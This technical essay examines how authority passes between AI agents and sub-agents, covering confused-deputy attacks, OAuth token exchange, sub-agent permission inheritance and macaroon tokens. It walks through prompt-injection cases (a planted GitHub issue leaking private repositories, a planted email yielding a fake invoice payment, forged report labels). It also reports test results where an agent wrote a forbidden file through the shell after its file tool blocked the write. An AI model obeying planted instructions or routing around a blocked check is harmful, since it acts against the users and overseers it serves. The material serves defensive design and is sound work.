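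A grant limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. Invariant Labs recommends limiting access this way but considers ordinary token permissions too rigid for agents. It proposes a rule, enforced outside the model, that lets an agent use only one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but the proposal is sound here because the agent had to switch repositories to find anything private. The rule would also block legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one repository to another.

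In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a narrower protection, in which its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access credentials. This addresses one damaging kind of leak, but the scan would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move abroad that the demonstration exposed, because neither is a credential.

### What a valid token proves

A token that passes all the checks shows that an authorisation server issued it for this service, that it hasn't expired, and that the grant covers the type of operation. Surapani and colleagues say it also proves that the request comes from a known runtime, the software that runs the agent. A bearer token proves this only if nobody has stolen it.

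The token doesn't show whether the bookkeeper wanted this particular call, whether the call belongs to the current task, or whose text led the model to make it. In the GitHub case, the service couldn't distinguish a pull request the user wanted from one caused by a stranger's issue.

More detailed tokens would narrow this gap. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the task involves, who may receive them or when the task ends. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can add details of a specific transaction, so a token could permit one payment of a stated amount to a stated account. The planted email could not then redirect the payment. But someone first has to turn "reconcile the month's invoices" into a list of permitted transactions, and the review describes this translation as an unsolved problem.

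The token rules still matter, because if there were no audience check, a malicious converter might get into the ledger without having to mislead any model.

### Authority that travels with a reference

Hardy's solution was for programs to request access with *capabilities* instead of file names. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. Tymshare's staff would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the file that should receive it. A customer without a capability for BILL could not make the compiler write to it by typing its name. Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities.

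Miller and colleagues argue more generally that if nobody can designate a resource without the right to use it, an attacker can't misdirect a deputy by naming a resource that the attacker may not use. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents for this reason. Surapani and colleagues go further, stating that under this discipline "the confused deputy cannot arise".

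In the GitHub case, the host would have given the agent a reference only to the public repository. Even if the issue had mentioned the private repositories, the agent could not have opened them. The bookkeeper's assistant would likewise have payment references only for approved accounts.

#### Attacks on the value instead of the target

A formal result contradicts the claim that the problem disappears. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, model programs that write to protected locations in memory. They consider a program free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every location an attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

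- The attacker cannot affect the final value in that location.
- The attacker could have written that value there directly.

They then describe a deputy that copies a value from a location the attacker can write to and stores it in one the attacker can't. The attacker never names the protected location, because the deputy already has a reference to it. Capabilities do not prevent this attack, because the attacker controls what the deputy writes, not where it writes. In another example, the attacker controls only a true-or-false value that determines which of two numbers the deputy writes.

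Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop every such attack if the deputy can never obtain a reference to a protected location. But the deputy then can't do work that requires access to a protected location, and they acknowledge that this restriction would make their language useless for almost all practical purposes.

The bookkeeper's assistant must be able to write to the ledger, so it is exposed to this kind of attack. A false invoice can change the amount the assistant enters, even if every reference it holds is legitimate.

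The researchers instead propose tracking which sources influenced each value and blocking writes to protected locations if any of those sources is untrusted. Their full version stops all the attacks in their model. Applied strictly, though, it would also stop the bookkeeping, because suppliers' invoices are supposed to affect the ledger. Their definition therefore lets a programmer endorse steps where outside influence is intended. For example, the size of a customer's program may properly affect the bill. For an agent, someone would have to decide which steps to exempt.

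The result refutes the strong claim by Surapani and colleagues, but not the more careful one by Miller and colleagues, who say only that capabilities eliminate a common type of confused deputy.

#### Choosing among references

Capabilities also help less when a task requires several of them. Miller and colleagues warn that a deputy must keep track of the purpose of each authority it holds, and that a deputy that tries each authority until one works can still be confused. If the user asks an agent to copy a fix from a private repository to a public one, the agent needs references to both, and an attacker can again use a planted issue to try to make it publish the wrong files.

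How much access each reference grants also matters. Surapani and colleagues note that a capability for an entire email interface still grants too much. They found no agent framework that enforces the object-capability discipline all the way from the user to the tool, and no work on combining that discipline with tasks stated in ordinary language.

Most capability systems keep references separate from ordinary data so that a program can't leak one by copying text. A language model works only with text, so an agent system built on capabilities would probably have to keep the real references in the host and give the model labels for them.

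The host would also have to choose the references before the model reads any untrusted text, because a model that has read the planted email could request whatever references the attacker wants. For a monthly reconciliation, the company can prepare a fixed set of references to the mailbox, November's ledger entries and the approved accounts. For an open-ended request, it may not be clear what the agent needs until it has started reading.

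## What a handoff passes to the next agent

Choosing the assistant's references in advance determines what the assistant can reach, but the assistant also gives the invoice checking to the checker, which needs its own access. The kind of handoff determines whether the checker can correct the ledger or pay a supplier. Developers use "handoff", or a similar term, for four different operations.

### Four kinds of handoff

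| Operation | Instructions | Context | Tools | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring a conversation | The new agent has its own | Usually the whole conversation | The new agent has its own | Those that the new agent's tools use |
| Spawning a sub-agent | A brief from the parent, plus the sub-agent's own standing instructions | Usually a fresh start | Often the parent's, unless the developer lists fewer | Often the parent's connections and user account |
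| Calling a remote agent | The caller's message | Only what the caller sends | The remote agent has its own | One that identifies the caller; the remote agent's tools use others |
| Making a formal grant | None | None | None | A new token with a stated scope |

In a *conversation transfer*, a new agent takes over from the one that was dealing with the user. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when a specialist should be responsible for the next response, for example when an agent that sorts customer requests passes one to a refund agent. OpenAI says that in its Agents SDK, a library for building agents, the new agent sees the whole earlier conversation unless the developer sets a filter. Tools stay with the agents the developer assigned them to.

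*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email. The research agent never gets the email tool, but if it hands over the conversation, text from the web pages it has read can reach the operations agent. In this example, every call to the email tool needs approval, and the handoff doesn't remove that rule because it is attached to the tool.

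Rules that belong to the first agent are easier to lose. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), passes on the conversation but removes system messages, which contain a developer's standing instructions to an agent. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* explains that these messages easily confuse other agents, especially if they refer to tools or objectives that don't apply. Removing them is sensible, but if only a line in the first agent's system message stopped it from emailing outsiders, the next agent doesn't receive that line.

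An agent that *spawns a sub-agent* stays in charge, and the sub-agent does a piece of work and reports back. Docker's agent software has separate tools for handing off and for spawning a sub-agent. According to Docker's *Handoff Tool*, `handoff` lets the new agent continue directly with the user, while `transfer_task` delegates a sub-task and collects the result.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent normally starts with its own system prompt, a brief that Claude writes, and the project's instruction files. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* says the brief is the only content the parent passes on. Suppose the bookkeeper told the assistant earlier not to touch the tax accounts. A sub-agent learns this only if the brief repeats it. The exception is a *fork*, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

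Copying all of an agent's memory to the next agent can also copy instructions that an attacker planted. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) distinguish sub-agents that inherit all of the parent's memory, a selected part, or none. They tested a standard installation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and found that sub-agents inherited memory without restriction and that nothing controlled which resources they could use. The faults persisted with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the framework caused them. Copying nothing can lose the user's restrictions, however, so developers have to choose what to copy.

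When the assistant *calls a remote agent*, such as the accounting firm's, the firm supplies that agent's instructions, tools and credentials. The assistant may need a credential to use the firm's service, but that credential doesn't give the firm's agent access to the company's ledger. For the firm's agent to correct the ledger itself, the company has to arrange access separately, for example through a formal grant.

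### Impersonation and delegation

The OAuth standard for such grants is RFC 8693, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues published as *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020). It lets a program exchange one token for another. Suppose the assistant has a token for reading and correcting the ledger on the bookkeeper's behalf, and the checker now needs one:

1. The program requesting the new token sends the authorisation server an existing one. This is the *subject token*, and it identifies the person whose rights are in question, here the bookkeeper.
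2. The program can add an *actor token*, which identifies the party that will use those rights, here the checker.
3. The authorisation server decides whether to allow the exchange and issues a new token.

Descope, a company that sells login software, explains that the type of grant depends on whether there is an actor token. A subject token alone results in *impersonation*. The new token names only the bookkeeper, so the ledger server can't tell the checker's requests from the bookkeeper's own. Using both tokens can result in *delegation*, in which the new token names the bookkeeper as the person represented and the checker as the one acting.

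If the checker later passes the work to a third agent, another exchange can add that agent to the record. The newest token then names the third agent as the current actor, the checker as the previous one, and the bookkeeper as the one they act for. This helps an investigator, who would otherwise see only the bookkeeper's name in the ledger's log.

However, the chain doesn't reduce what anyone can do. A token lists the parties separately from its scope, the operations it permits, so adding a party doesn't change the scope. If the bookkeeper's token permits corrections to the ledger, the third agent's token can permit them too, even if it completely and accurately lists everyone who passed the right along. The standard also requires services to treat earlier actors in the chain as information only and to base their decisions on the current one.

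Narrowing the rights that are passed on takes a separate step. The program can request a smaller scope, such as reading November's entries, or the authorisation server can have a policy of cutting scopes at each exchange. RFC 8693 permits this but leaves it to the people who set up the system. Another optional field, `may_act`, lists the parties that may exchange the token. It gives the issuer some control over who receives the bookkeeper's rights but doesn't limit which rights they receive.

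*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compares nine standards and reaches the same conclusion. It rates token exchange as fully able to trace a right back to a person but only partly able to narrow that right. It rates two less common kinds of token, macaroons and Biscuit, as fully able to do both. Holders of these tokens can add restrictions but cannot remove any.

Existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal to the body that maintains OAuth. At present, a service may have to infer the person who authorised the work, the agent doing it or the registered application from one of the other two. The proposal would give each its own field.

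### Does write permission transfer by default?

The most direct evidence on spawned sub-agents comes from an October 2026 experiment. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three command-line agents used by programmers: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run took place in a fresh, isolated container with no internet access. All three agents used the same OpenAI model, so the choice of model could not explain differences between them.

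The researchers ran each product in three permission modes: a default mode, one for editing files and one that bypasses permission checks. They ran each of the nine combinations of product and mode five times, comparing whether the parent and its sub-agent could write a file outside the working folder. They judged the outcome from the files in the container afterwards rather than from the agents' reports.

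In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the folder if and only if its parent could. Li and colleagues conclude that sub-agents inherit their parent's full authority.

The result doesn't prove that exceptions never occur. As the researchers point out, five clean runs in one combination are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The runs also covered only one kind of write in particular versions of three products. But the pattern held in every combination, and for Claude Code it matches the published rules.

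#### What Claude Code's documentation says

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code sub-agent inherits the main conversation's tools by default, including those from MCP servers. Claude Code removes a few, such as the tool for asking the user a question. A background sub-agent loses more, but keeps every MCP tool, the file-editing tools and the shell, which lets it run commands on the computer. In the invoice case, the checker would therefore receive the payment tool unless the developer excluded it.

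The permission mode, which determines what an agent may do without asking, follows its own rules:

| Mode of the main session | What runs without asking the user | Mode of the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | The same |
| `acceptEdits` | File edits and some file commands in the working folder | The same |
| `auto` | Routine actions, and others that a second model approves | The same |
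| `plan` | Research, but no edits to source files | The same |
| `default` | Mainly reading | The one in the sub-agent's definition, with exceptions, or else the same |

In the first three rows, Claude Code ignores any mode the developer chose for the sub-agent. If a developer sets the checker to need approval for every change, that setting has no effect in a session that skips approvals. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that inheriting `bypassPermissions` gives a sub-agent full access to the system without any approval, and that the sub-agent may have different instructions and be less constrained than the main agent.

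In the last row, the sub-agent can have a more permissive mode than its parent. For example, a sub-agent whose definition sets `acceptEdits` can make edits without asking, even if the main session asks before each one. Since version 2.1.267, a definition can no longer raise a sub-agent to `bypassPermissions`. A definition can also connect a sub-agent to an MCP server that the main conversation can't use.

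Permission can also pass from a sub-agent back to the main agent. When a background sub-agent needs approval, the question appears in the user's main session. An answer that lasts for the rest of the session also applies to the main conversation. A bookkeeper who approves a type of ledger correction for the checker, a sub-agent, may also have approved it for the main assistant.

Developers can limit a sub-agent by listing the tools it may use or naming tools to remove. Claude Code's built-in Explore agent, for instance, searches code but can't use the tools for writing and editing files. A rule that denies an action applies in every mode.

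But a short list of tools can permit more than it seems to. In one example, Anthropic gives a sub-agent three tools for reading and searching, plus the shell, and describes it as unable to edit or write files, although a shell can do both. Li and colleagues found that the products check file paths inside individual tools, so a shell command can complete a write that the file tool blocked. In all five runs with a live model, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after its file tool had blocked the write. Whether Anthropic's example sub-agent is read-only therefore depends on the permission mode and on any sandbox around the shell.

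#### When the documentation was wrong

Documented limits are only useful if the product enforces them. Claude's dynamic workflows are scripts, written by Claude, that run many sub-agents at once. The documentation stated that these sub-agents always ran in `acceptEdits` mode, whatever the mode of the user's session. PromptArmor, a company that monitors the risks of AI products, tested version 2.1.168 and reports in *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* that the sub-agents inherited the session's mode instead.

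A user who had started a session in `bypassPermissions` could therefore have launched dozens of agents and expected them to ask before running commands. The agents could have run untrusted shell commands, called MCP servers, generated network traffic and edited protected files, according to PromptArmor, but it doesn't report that any of this happened to a customer. PromptArmor published its warning shortly before Anthropic was due to switch the feature on for all users on 8 June 2026.

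According to Anthropic's current documentation, workflow sub-agents follow the same rules as other sub-agents, which matches what PromptArmor observed. Under the old description, the sub-agents would have edited files without asking even in a session that asks before every edit. The current rules are therefore stricter than the old description in that kind of session, but much looser in one that skips approvals. A company relying on the old page would have misjudged both cases and could have discovered this only by testing.

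#### Credentials and unfinished work

A sub-agent on the same computer can sometimes use credentials that nobody handed to it. Li and colleagues found that under Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, and programs often keep access keys there. When asked to read such a key, Codex CLI's agent printed it in five runs out of five and Claude Code's in four out of five, while Gemini CLI's masked it every time. All three products used the same model and none blocked the reading, so the masking in Gemini CLI came from the model's behaviour in that setting.

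A restriction that works only by leaving a tool off a list is weaker when agents share a user account. If the checker has a shell and runs under the assistant's account, it may be able to find the key to the payment server without having the payment tool. Running the two agents in separate accounts or containers would prevent this.

Cancelling a task doesn't always end the access either. In the same tests, Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI gave its agent no stop command. Cai and colleagues found a different fault in OpenClaw, where a sub-agent could shut down a sibling it had not started.

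#### Frameworks and other coding agents

Many companies build agents with a general framework rather than use a finished product. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three such frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with MCP's authorisation rules. They looked for eight protections, including narrower rights at each handoff, tokens that work only for their intended holder, quick revocation, and checks outside the model. None of the three frameworks provided any of the eight by default.

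To reach these verdicts, the researchers ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model and saw it execute tool calls outside the agent's task. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code that runs tools, and for MCP, the specification. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that supplies the missing protections, but they name the versions they examined, so others can check the finding. They also acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

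MCP did better because it requires tokens to be issued for a specific server and supports short token lifetimes. The researchers' two tables are inconsistent on whether MCP covers credential rotation, revocation and audit trails. According to both, nothing in MCP narrows rights as they pass from one agent to the next.

The finding about the frameworks is that nothing in them stops a sub-agent from using whatever access it has. This is weaker than "write permission transfers", because the developer decides how much access the sub-agent gets, and may give the checker two reading tools or pass it the assistant's own credential. Dantuluri and Sundi also built a model of common practice in which every sub-agent receives the same broad credential, and it failed against all four types of attack they considered. This result follows from how they built the model and doesn't show how many real systems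 work that way.

Results for general-purpose frameworks such as LangGraph and AutoGen don't carry over to coding agents, or vice versa. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents, about four million lines in all, and found that none runs on such a framework. The agents' developers wrote their own code for starting sub-agents and checking permissions.

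Those parts vary widely. Aider has no sub-agents by design, so inheritance doesn't apply. Claude Code's sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation. Mini-SWE-Agent's safety controls are limits on cost and steps. Codex CLI combines written policies, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Because the designs differ so much, the 45 runs on three products are poor evidence about the other eight.

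Whether write permission passes to the next agent depends on the kind of handoff. When any of the three tested command-line agents spawns a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets write permission by default. In a conversation transfer like the one in OpenAI's SDK, the new agent uses the tools its developer gave it and doesn't inherit write permission from the previous agent. A remote agent reached through A2A receives none of the caller's permissions merely by accepting a task. In a token exchange, write permission transfers if the new token's scope includes it, however carefully the token records the people and agents involved.

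### Labels on a sub-agent's report

A sub-agent sends its report back to the parent agent. If text in the report could pass as a message from the user, the parent's model would treat a planted instruction as if it had the user's authority. The programs that run these agents therefore label the report with its sender.

Li and colleagues tested whether a sub-agent could forge that label by writing a false one into its own report. Claude Code indented every line of the report and rewrote the forged label. Gemini CLI wrapped the report in a data format that marks where the report begins and ends. In both products, the forged label could not pass for the real one. Codex CLI placed the report unchanged beneath a plain-text label, so the forged label was indistinguishable from the real one. The researchers did not test whether a forged label changes what the parent agent does.

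Claude Code also scans each final report before the parent reads it. According to Anthropic's page on sub-agents, the scan alters text that imitates the program's messages or the start of a user's turn, so that it reads as ordinary text. If a report imitates a system message or mentions settings that skip permission checks, the scan adds a warning line. It removes nothing and does not check whether the content is malicious. A header for the parent identifies any instructions or claims of approval in the report as the sub-agent's words, which carry no authority from the user.

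Anthropic explains that in auto mode, a second model reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, the actions that need review while it runs, and finally the work and the report together. If the last review finds a problem, the parent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. The parent's model then decides what to do with the report, subject to any checks on the tool calls that follow.

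A reliable label stops a report from passing as the bookkeeper's own order and lets the program tell real approvals from claimed ones. In Claude Code, for example, no message from another agent counts as the user's answer to a permission prompt. But the label only shows who wrote the text, and the parent may have good reason to act on text from that sender.

### A read-only sub-agent whose report the parent obeys

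Suppose the company has done all of this properly. The checker has tools for reading the mailbox and the ledger, no shell, and a read-only ledger account. It runs under its own user account, without access to the assistant's keys. It reads the planted email and reports that invoice 1047, which is fake, matches the ledger, and the assistant pays the invoice.

Authority over the payment passed to the checker and then to the email's sender, even though no agent transferred any permissions and each check on a tool call gave the correct answer. This is another case of the confused deputy, with the sub-agent's report in place of the customer's command.

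Labels offer little protection here. Under Claude Code's header, the parent should give no special standing to *instructions* in the report, but "Invoice 1047 matches" is a statement of fact that the assistant had asked for. If a parent disregarded its sub-agents' findings, it would have no reason to use sub-agents.

The checker's authority can be defined more exactly. Let *r* be any report the checker could return, and let *f*(*r*) be the set of changes the assistant makes after reading it. The checker has no authority over those changes if *f*(*r*) is the same for every possible report, and its authority increases the more *f*(*r*) differs between reports. This definition doesn't depend on the checker's tools, so removing its write tools doesn't guarantee that it has no authority.

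For a free-text report, *f* depends on how a language model reacts to wording that nobody has seen yet. A cautious company should assume the worst case, which is that for every change the assistant is allowed to make, some report would lead the assistant to make it. The checker's authority over changes is then as large as the assistant's write permission, even though the checker has none itself.

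The company can limit the checker's influence on the assistant by allowing fewer possible reports, as the strict schema with three verdicts does. Claude Code's workflows can enforce such a schema, and the call fails if the output still doesn't fit after five attempts. Three verdicts for each of forty invoices still allow 3⁴⁰ possible reports, about twelve billion billion. But as long as the assistant doesn't read the emails itself, the checker can influence only which of the forty invoices the assistant pays.

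The other way is to make the assistant's actions depend less on the report, as the comparison with the original order does. That comparison has to use a source that the email's sender can't influence, and ordinary code would do it more reliably than a model would.

This definition gives write authority to almost everything. For example, the bank's exchange-rate feed has write authority over the company's money because it affects how much the assistant pays for a foreign invoice. The company accepts this because it wants the rate to affect the amount. The important questions are whether somebody intended each influence and how large it is. The company wants the checker's verdict to determine whether the assistant pays a genuine invoice, but it doesn't want a sentence in an email to determine where the money goes.

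An ordinary review of access rights would miss such influence, so a reviewer has to trace where the reports go. AGENTFLOW automates part of this by reading an agent system's source code and graphing which agents, tools and memory stores can pass information to one another. Across 5,399 real programs, it found 238 cases in which untrusted input could reach a powerful tool through a prompt, though this count isn't limited to handoffs. The graph shows every route the code permits, including routes the model may never take, so someone still has to judge which matter.

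## Whether write permission should transfer

The company can't keep the checker's report from influencing payments, but it can decide what the checker may do directly. The assistant can correct the ledger and pay suppliers. When the assistant delegates invoice checking, the checker could inherit all of the assistant's rights, receive some of them, use rights of its own, or wait for the bookkeeper to approve a new grant.

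### Four answers

One view is that the checker should inherit all of the assistant's permissions, because the bookkeeper authorised the task and how the software divides it among model loops is an engineering detail. The checker often runs the same model as the assistant, in the same program and under the same user account, so there is no obvious reason to trust it less. Command-line agents already work this way by default. A checker with too few rights may also fail halfway through, and the assistant then has to read the suspicious emails itself while it has access to the payment tool. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, call this arrangement "full delegation" and equate it with impersonation.

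One option is to pass the checker only the subset of rights it needs to check invoices. If the planted email misleads the checker, it can't change the ledger or pay anyone itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, requires this whenever an agent passes on part of its work, so that a breach at the edge of a network doesn't spread through it. Surapani and colleagues write that in a well-formed system, authority never widens as it passes from one principal to the next.

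*The recipient uses its own rights.* The accounting firm's agent reads the ledger through an account the company opened for the firm, and somebody reviewed the account's permissions before any task began. No credential passes between agents, so nobody can intercept one, and the rights don't depend on what the assistant's model decides. Tomašev and colleagues consider standing permissions suitable for routine work that is easy to undo. An agent could qualify through membership of an organisation, a current safety certificate or a good reputation score. The weakness is that the firm's agent can become a confused deputy.

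The agent can ask the user, since only the bookkeeper knows what "reconcile" was supposed to include. Approving one correction to one entry, when the agent needs it, is about as narrow as a grant can be. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such just-in-time grants for high-stakes fields such as healthcare, with human approval where appropriate. But Bucci warns in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that people who face too many requests grant broad authority to stop the interruptions. A system that asks about everything can therefore end up giving sub-agents almost as much authority as they would have if they inherited all of it.

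A company can combine these answers. It could pass the checker a subset of permissions, give the accounting firm a standing read-only account, and ask the bookkeeper before paying a new supplier. A subset is the best default for sub-agents inside the company, although the argument for it is weaker than its supporters often suggest.

### The argument for a subset

The argument rests on four claims, each of which faces a serious objection.

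*Attackers can mislead a sub-agent.* Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, assumes that attackers will eventually take over some component, and cites a Gray Swan test of 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models sometimes followed planted instructions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The assistant usually runs the same model as the checker, so whatever misleads the checker could mislead the assistant too, but the checker reads strangers' emails, while the assistant reads a report that the company can restrict to three verdicts. It therefore makes sense to give the fewest dangerous rights to the agent that reads the most hostile text.

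Passing an agent only a subset of permissions limits what it may do directly, but not the harm it can cause indirectly. A read-only checker can still cause a payment by calling a false invoice correct. An agent's authority limits its total harm only if authority is defined to include such indirect effects. Agents can also exceed an overall limit together while each stays within its own. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one, so the company ends up with two items. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before acting. The system must check the limit and make the reservation in a single step, or two agents could both take the last item.

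Limiting the checker to a subset of permissions is still useful, even though the objection shows that it is not enough. Without write permission, a misled checker can do harm only through the assistant, where the company can add safeguards.

*A subtask needs fewer rights than the whole task.* The rights an agent needs also depend on how it does the work. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. In one, the agent processes approved records locally. In the other, it retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task didn't require sharing the data. Limiting the agent to the rights its plan needs would still allow that unnecessary sharing. The system should therefore look first for a plan that does the job well enough with the rights already available.

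Agents may also discover during a task that they need more access, for example when an invoice refers to a contract that nobody mentioned at the start. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting limited access for exploration, then treating any extension as a separate request. This keeps the first grant small, but it brings back some of the interruptions that passing on a subset of permissions was meant to avoid.

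*Software outside the model can state and check what the subtask needs.* The easy half is checking that each new grant gives no more rights than its parent. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a service that does this without a language model. An automated check of the design covered 2.7 million states and found no violation of this rule or of five others.

The other half is to check whether the *description* of a subtask fits what the user originally wanted, which requires a judgement about language. When Patil's attackers carefully paraphrased their malicious subtasks, the intent check caught only 3 of 23 (13%). Even an honest description can be ambiguous. For example, "Reconcile the month's invoices" doesn't specify whether the checker may correct a misspelt supplier name.

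If the assistant's model decides whether to pass on write permission, an attacker can try to influence the decision. The planted email might lead the checker to report that it needs write access to fix an entry, and the assistant might agree. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because the company's elaborate system would then enforce a grant that the attacker helped to shape.

If an attacker already controls the assistant, granting the checker too much authority adds little danger, because the assistant can make the payment itself. The main extra danger is that the checker may keep running after somebody stops the assistant. The excess grant matters more if the assistant is merely careless or open to persuasion, because it gives dangerous rights to the agent that read the email.

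The company can take much of this choice away from the model. For a monthly reconciliation, it can write the checker's list of rights once, before any agent reads an email. It can also limit what the assistant may pass on, which Tomašev and colleagues call a meta-permission. An agent may be competent to make payments without being competent to judge which other agents should make them. But a complete ban on passing rights goes too far. Bucci warns that agents then share credentials, because they have no way to hand over narrower rights.

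Zhou and Zhang distinguish between resolving a choice and expanding a grant, which helps when the checker asks for more permission. A trusted directory can show which account belongs to a supplier the bookkeeper has approved, because this only fills in a detail, but it cannot authorise payments to someone new. By the same reasoning, the checker's request to change the ledger should go to the bookkeeper, however convincing the explanation is.

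For open-ended work, nobody has a list prepared in advance, so the subset will partly be a guess. The argument is therefore strong for repeated tasks with known steps but much weaker for a research assistant that finds out what it needs by exploring.

### The rule as an intersection

Muruaga states the rule for passing a subset as a calculation that the infrastructure performs at each handoff, without consulting the agent:

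child's rights = parent's rights ∩ rights the role needs

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the child receives only rights that appear in both sets. Muruaga's full definition applies the intersection separately to the resources an agent may reach, the types of action it may take, and the classes of data it may handle. Prohibitions accumulate, so the child is subject to every ban on its parent and every ban attached to its own role.

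In the invoice case, the assistant has six rights, since it can read and write in each of three systems. The company's role for invoice checkers includes reading the mailbox, the ledger and a contract archive. The assistant has no access to the archive, so it can't pass that right on, and the checker receives only the rights to read the mailbox and the ledger.

Suppose the checker then finds a wrong amount and starts a further sub-agent, the corrector, whose role includes reading and changing the ledger.

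| Right | Assistant holds | Checker's role needs | Checker receives | Corrector's role needs | Corrector receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | yes | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Send email | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Read the ledger | yes | yes | **yes** | yes | **yes** |
| Change the ledger | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Read payment records | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Make payments | yes | no | no | no | no |
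| Read the contract archive | no | yes | no | no | no |

The corrector can't change the ledger, even though its role requires doing so and the assistant has write permission, because its parent, the checker, had already lost that permission. To get the entry corrected, the checker has to report the problem to the assistant, which can make the correction or start a corrector itself. This is less convenient, but it prevents an agent that has read the planted email from creating another agent with more power than it has.

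Muruaga proves that the harm an agent can reach never increases from one handoff to the next. This holds because an intersection can't contain anything missing from the parent's set, and each child inherits the record of how much of the damage limit its parent has used. But the reachable harm can stay the same, and whether it decreases depends on the role list. If a developer writes a role that needs everything, the intersection removes nothing.

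The software also has to recognise when one right includes another. "Read the ledger" includes "read November's entries", but a program that compares the two phrases will find no match. Ibrahim and Li point out that each field needs its own ordering of scopes, and they use existing structures where they can, such as documents inside folders inside workspaces.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) compares five properties: the purpose of the work, the labels on the data, the permitted operations, the destinations for the output, and the number of further handoffs allowed. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may send results to the user or to internal systems. The agent creates a formatter that may only rework the text and send it to the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address to the formatter's destinations, the system refuses the grant before the formatter starts.

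Muruaga's intersection would drop the extra right and continue. Refusal reveals the mistake immediately, which helps a developer and leaves a trace of a possible attack. Dropping the right lets harmless work proceed, but the new agent may fail later for reasons its parent can't see. The corrector, for example, would start normally and fail when it tried to write.

Both designs control only the rights that pass through the handoff. Bucci notes that a recipient can combine the rights it receives with those it already has. If the checker also has its own account that can change the ledger, the intersection gives a false sense of security. Ibrahim and Li avoid this by letting an agent act only through a delegation from a user. An agent can open a document if that user may open it and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the document belongs to. If the bookkeeper loses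 access to the ledger, so do all the agents working for the bookkeeper.

### Tokens that can only shrink

The ledger server needs a way to check these limits when a call arrives. Macaroons, which date from 2014, are tokens that holders can restrict further but never loosen. They rely on a keyed hash, a short code calculated from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the key can recalculate the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code.

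1. The ledger server creates a token for the assistant. It uses a secret key, *k*, to calculate a code from the token's identifier: *s*₀ = *H*(*k*, identifier).
2. Before passing the token to the checker, the assistant's host adds the line "read only". It calculates a new code from this line, using the old code as the key: *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "read only"). It passes on the text and *s*₁, and keeps *s*₀ to itself.
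3. If the checker starts another agent, its host can add "November only" in the same way and pass on *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "November only").
4. When a call arrives, the server starts from *k* and repeats the calculation for every line. If the result matches the code on the token, the server checks that the call obeys each restriction.

To remove the "read only" restriction, the checker would need *s*₀, which it can't calculate from *s*₁. The host can add a restriction without contacting the server, so narrowing a token takes almost no time.

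In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) observe that capabilities are easy to pass but not easy to narrow, and that agents now need the restrictions macaroons offer "at protocol scale". Zhou and Zhang mention CAPMAS, a system that chooses an agent's scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions, then issues macaroons. The cryptography stops later agents from widening that scope, but it can't correct the scope if CAPMAS chose it poorly.

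Adding a restriction to a macaroon is also optional, so a careless host can pass the assistant's token on unchanged. If the checker can read the assistant's memory or environment variables, it can take the original token and use it instead of the narrower one.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses signed chains instead. A policy engine outside the model checks each proposed tool call and, if it approves, issues a token for one action on one resource. The token also specifies the agent, session, declared purpose, expiry time and maximum number of calls. In the sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call.

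An agent can sign a child token for another agent if the company's policy allows that kind of handoff. The child token covers the same action and resource as its parent. It can't last longer or permit more calls, and it must allow fewer further handoffs. When the second agent makes a call, a gateway starts with the newest token and works back to the one that the policy engine issued. At each step it checks the signature, the limits and whether anyone has revoked the token.

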